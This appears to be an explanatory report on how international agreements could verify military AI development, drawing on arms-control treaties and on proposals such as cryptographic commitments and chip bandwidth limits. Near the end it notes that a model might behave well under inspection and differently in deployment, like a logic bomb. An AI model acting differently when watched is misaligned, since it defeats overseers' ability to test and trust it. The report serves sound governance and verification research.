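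The return step is weaker for AI models than for uranium because models can be copied. Inspectors can measure the fuel that comes out of a submarine, but a government that says it has deleted a model may have kept a copy. The United States and China, whose declarations matter most, also might not accept such a clause. The NPT requires declarations from states without nuclear weapons but makes them voluntary for the five nuclear powers, and both countries would probably expect to be treated like the nuclear powers.

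The 1963 test ban shows what may follow if drafters leave out whatever is hard to check. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* observes that neither side's number came from a technical expert, and that each reflected how much doubt its government would tolerate. The treaty therefore excluded underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. Testing moved underground and continued for decades. The treaty was worth having because it reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop the development of new weapons. If an AI standard exempted military training runs because they were hard to inspect, some of the most sensitive development could move into military programmes.

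### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into military sites and lets the host country cover what they do not need to see. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had a similar first stage. To tell the two apart, American inspectors watched the gate of the SS-25 factory and could scan part of what came out, without taking anything apart.

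Harack and colleagues describe how inspectors might do something comparable with a model.

1. Chips or network devices in the state's own data centre produce a "cryptographic commitment" to the model, its code and its data. This is a short string that fixes exactly what the data were without revealing them.
2. The state later brings the data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together. The commitment shows that these are the same data.
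3. Programs that both sides have reviewed test whether the training or the model complied with the rules. Only the result leaves the building.

A defence ministry could in principle show that a model trained on intelligence reports had passed a safety test without revealing the reports or the model. All the hardware involved would first need joint inspection, then continuous monitoring.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a simpler but less precise method: limiting how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large distributed training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see any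 code, so an army could keep its questions and answers secret.

### Which verification papers cover military projects

Much research on AI governance leaves the military out, but these four papers on verification cover it to different degrees.

| Work | Are military projects covered? | What would inspectors check? | What stays outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Yes, expressly, along with intelligence agencies | Computation in data centres | Most of the detail of AI-enabled weapons |
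| Baker and colleagues | Yes, if they use thousands of chips for months | Models, data and code | Small models |
| Scher and Thiergart | In effect, since the assumed cheats are governments | Where chips are, the size of training runs, whether model tests are genuine | Chips that do not count as AI chips |
| Scher and colleagues | The same limits apply to every training run | Chips and AI research | Use of existing models |

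Harack and colleagues are the most useful source here because they assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI in secret and that treaties may have to cover those uses. In July 2025 they judged that nobody could yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. They rated the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited at the time, and still limited after the same effort. This difference supports regulating training, which happens in large buildings, before trying to regulate how weapons such as drones behave.

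The estimates assume more goodwill than governments have shown. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research, although physical inspections could replace some of them immediately. Baker and colleagues list six independent layers of checks, three of which rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Those three are the closest to ready, but they seem weakest for military projects, where staff choose their careers partly out of loyalty and disclosure can be a crime. The layers that rely on hardware would be easy to evade until researchers solve a long list of problems.

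None of these methods shows whether the tests themselves are any good. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the difficulty to a logic bomb, malicious code that does nothing unusual until it is triggered. A model might behave well under inspection and differently in use, whereas a missile looks the same to a scanner whether or not anyone plans to fire it. Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could help with this problem, though it would not verify anything.

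Harack and colleagues also advise governments to avoid putting AI data centres next to sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors could later visit the data centres without seeing anything else. The American plan to designate some AI data centres as critical defence facilities runs counter to this advice.
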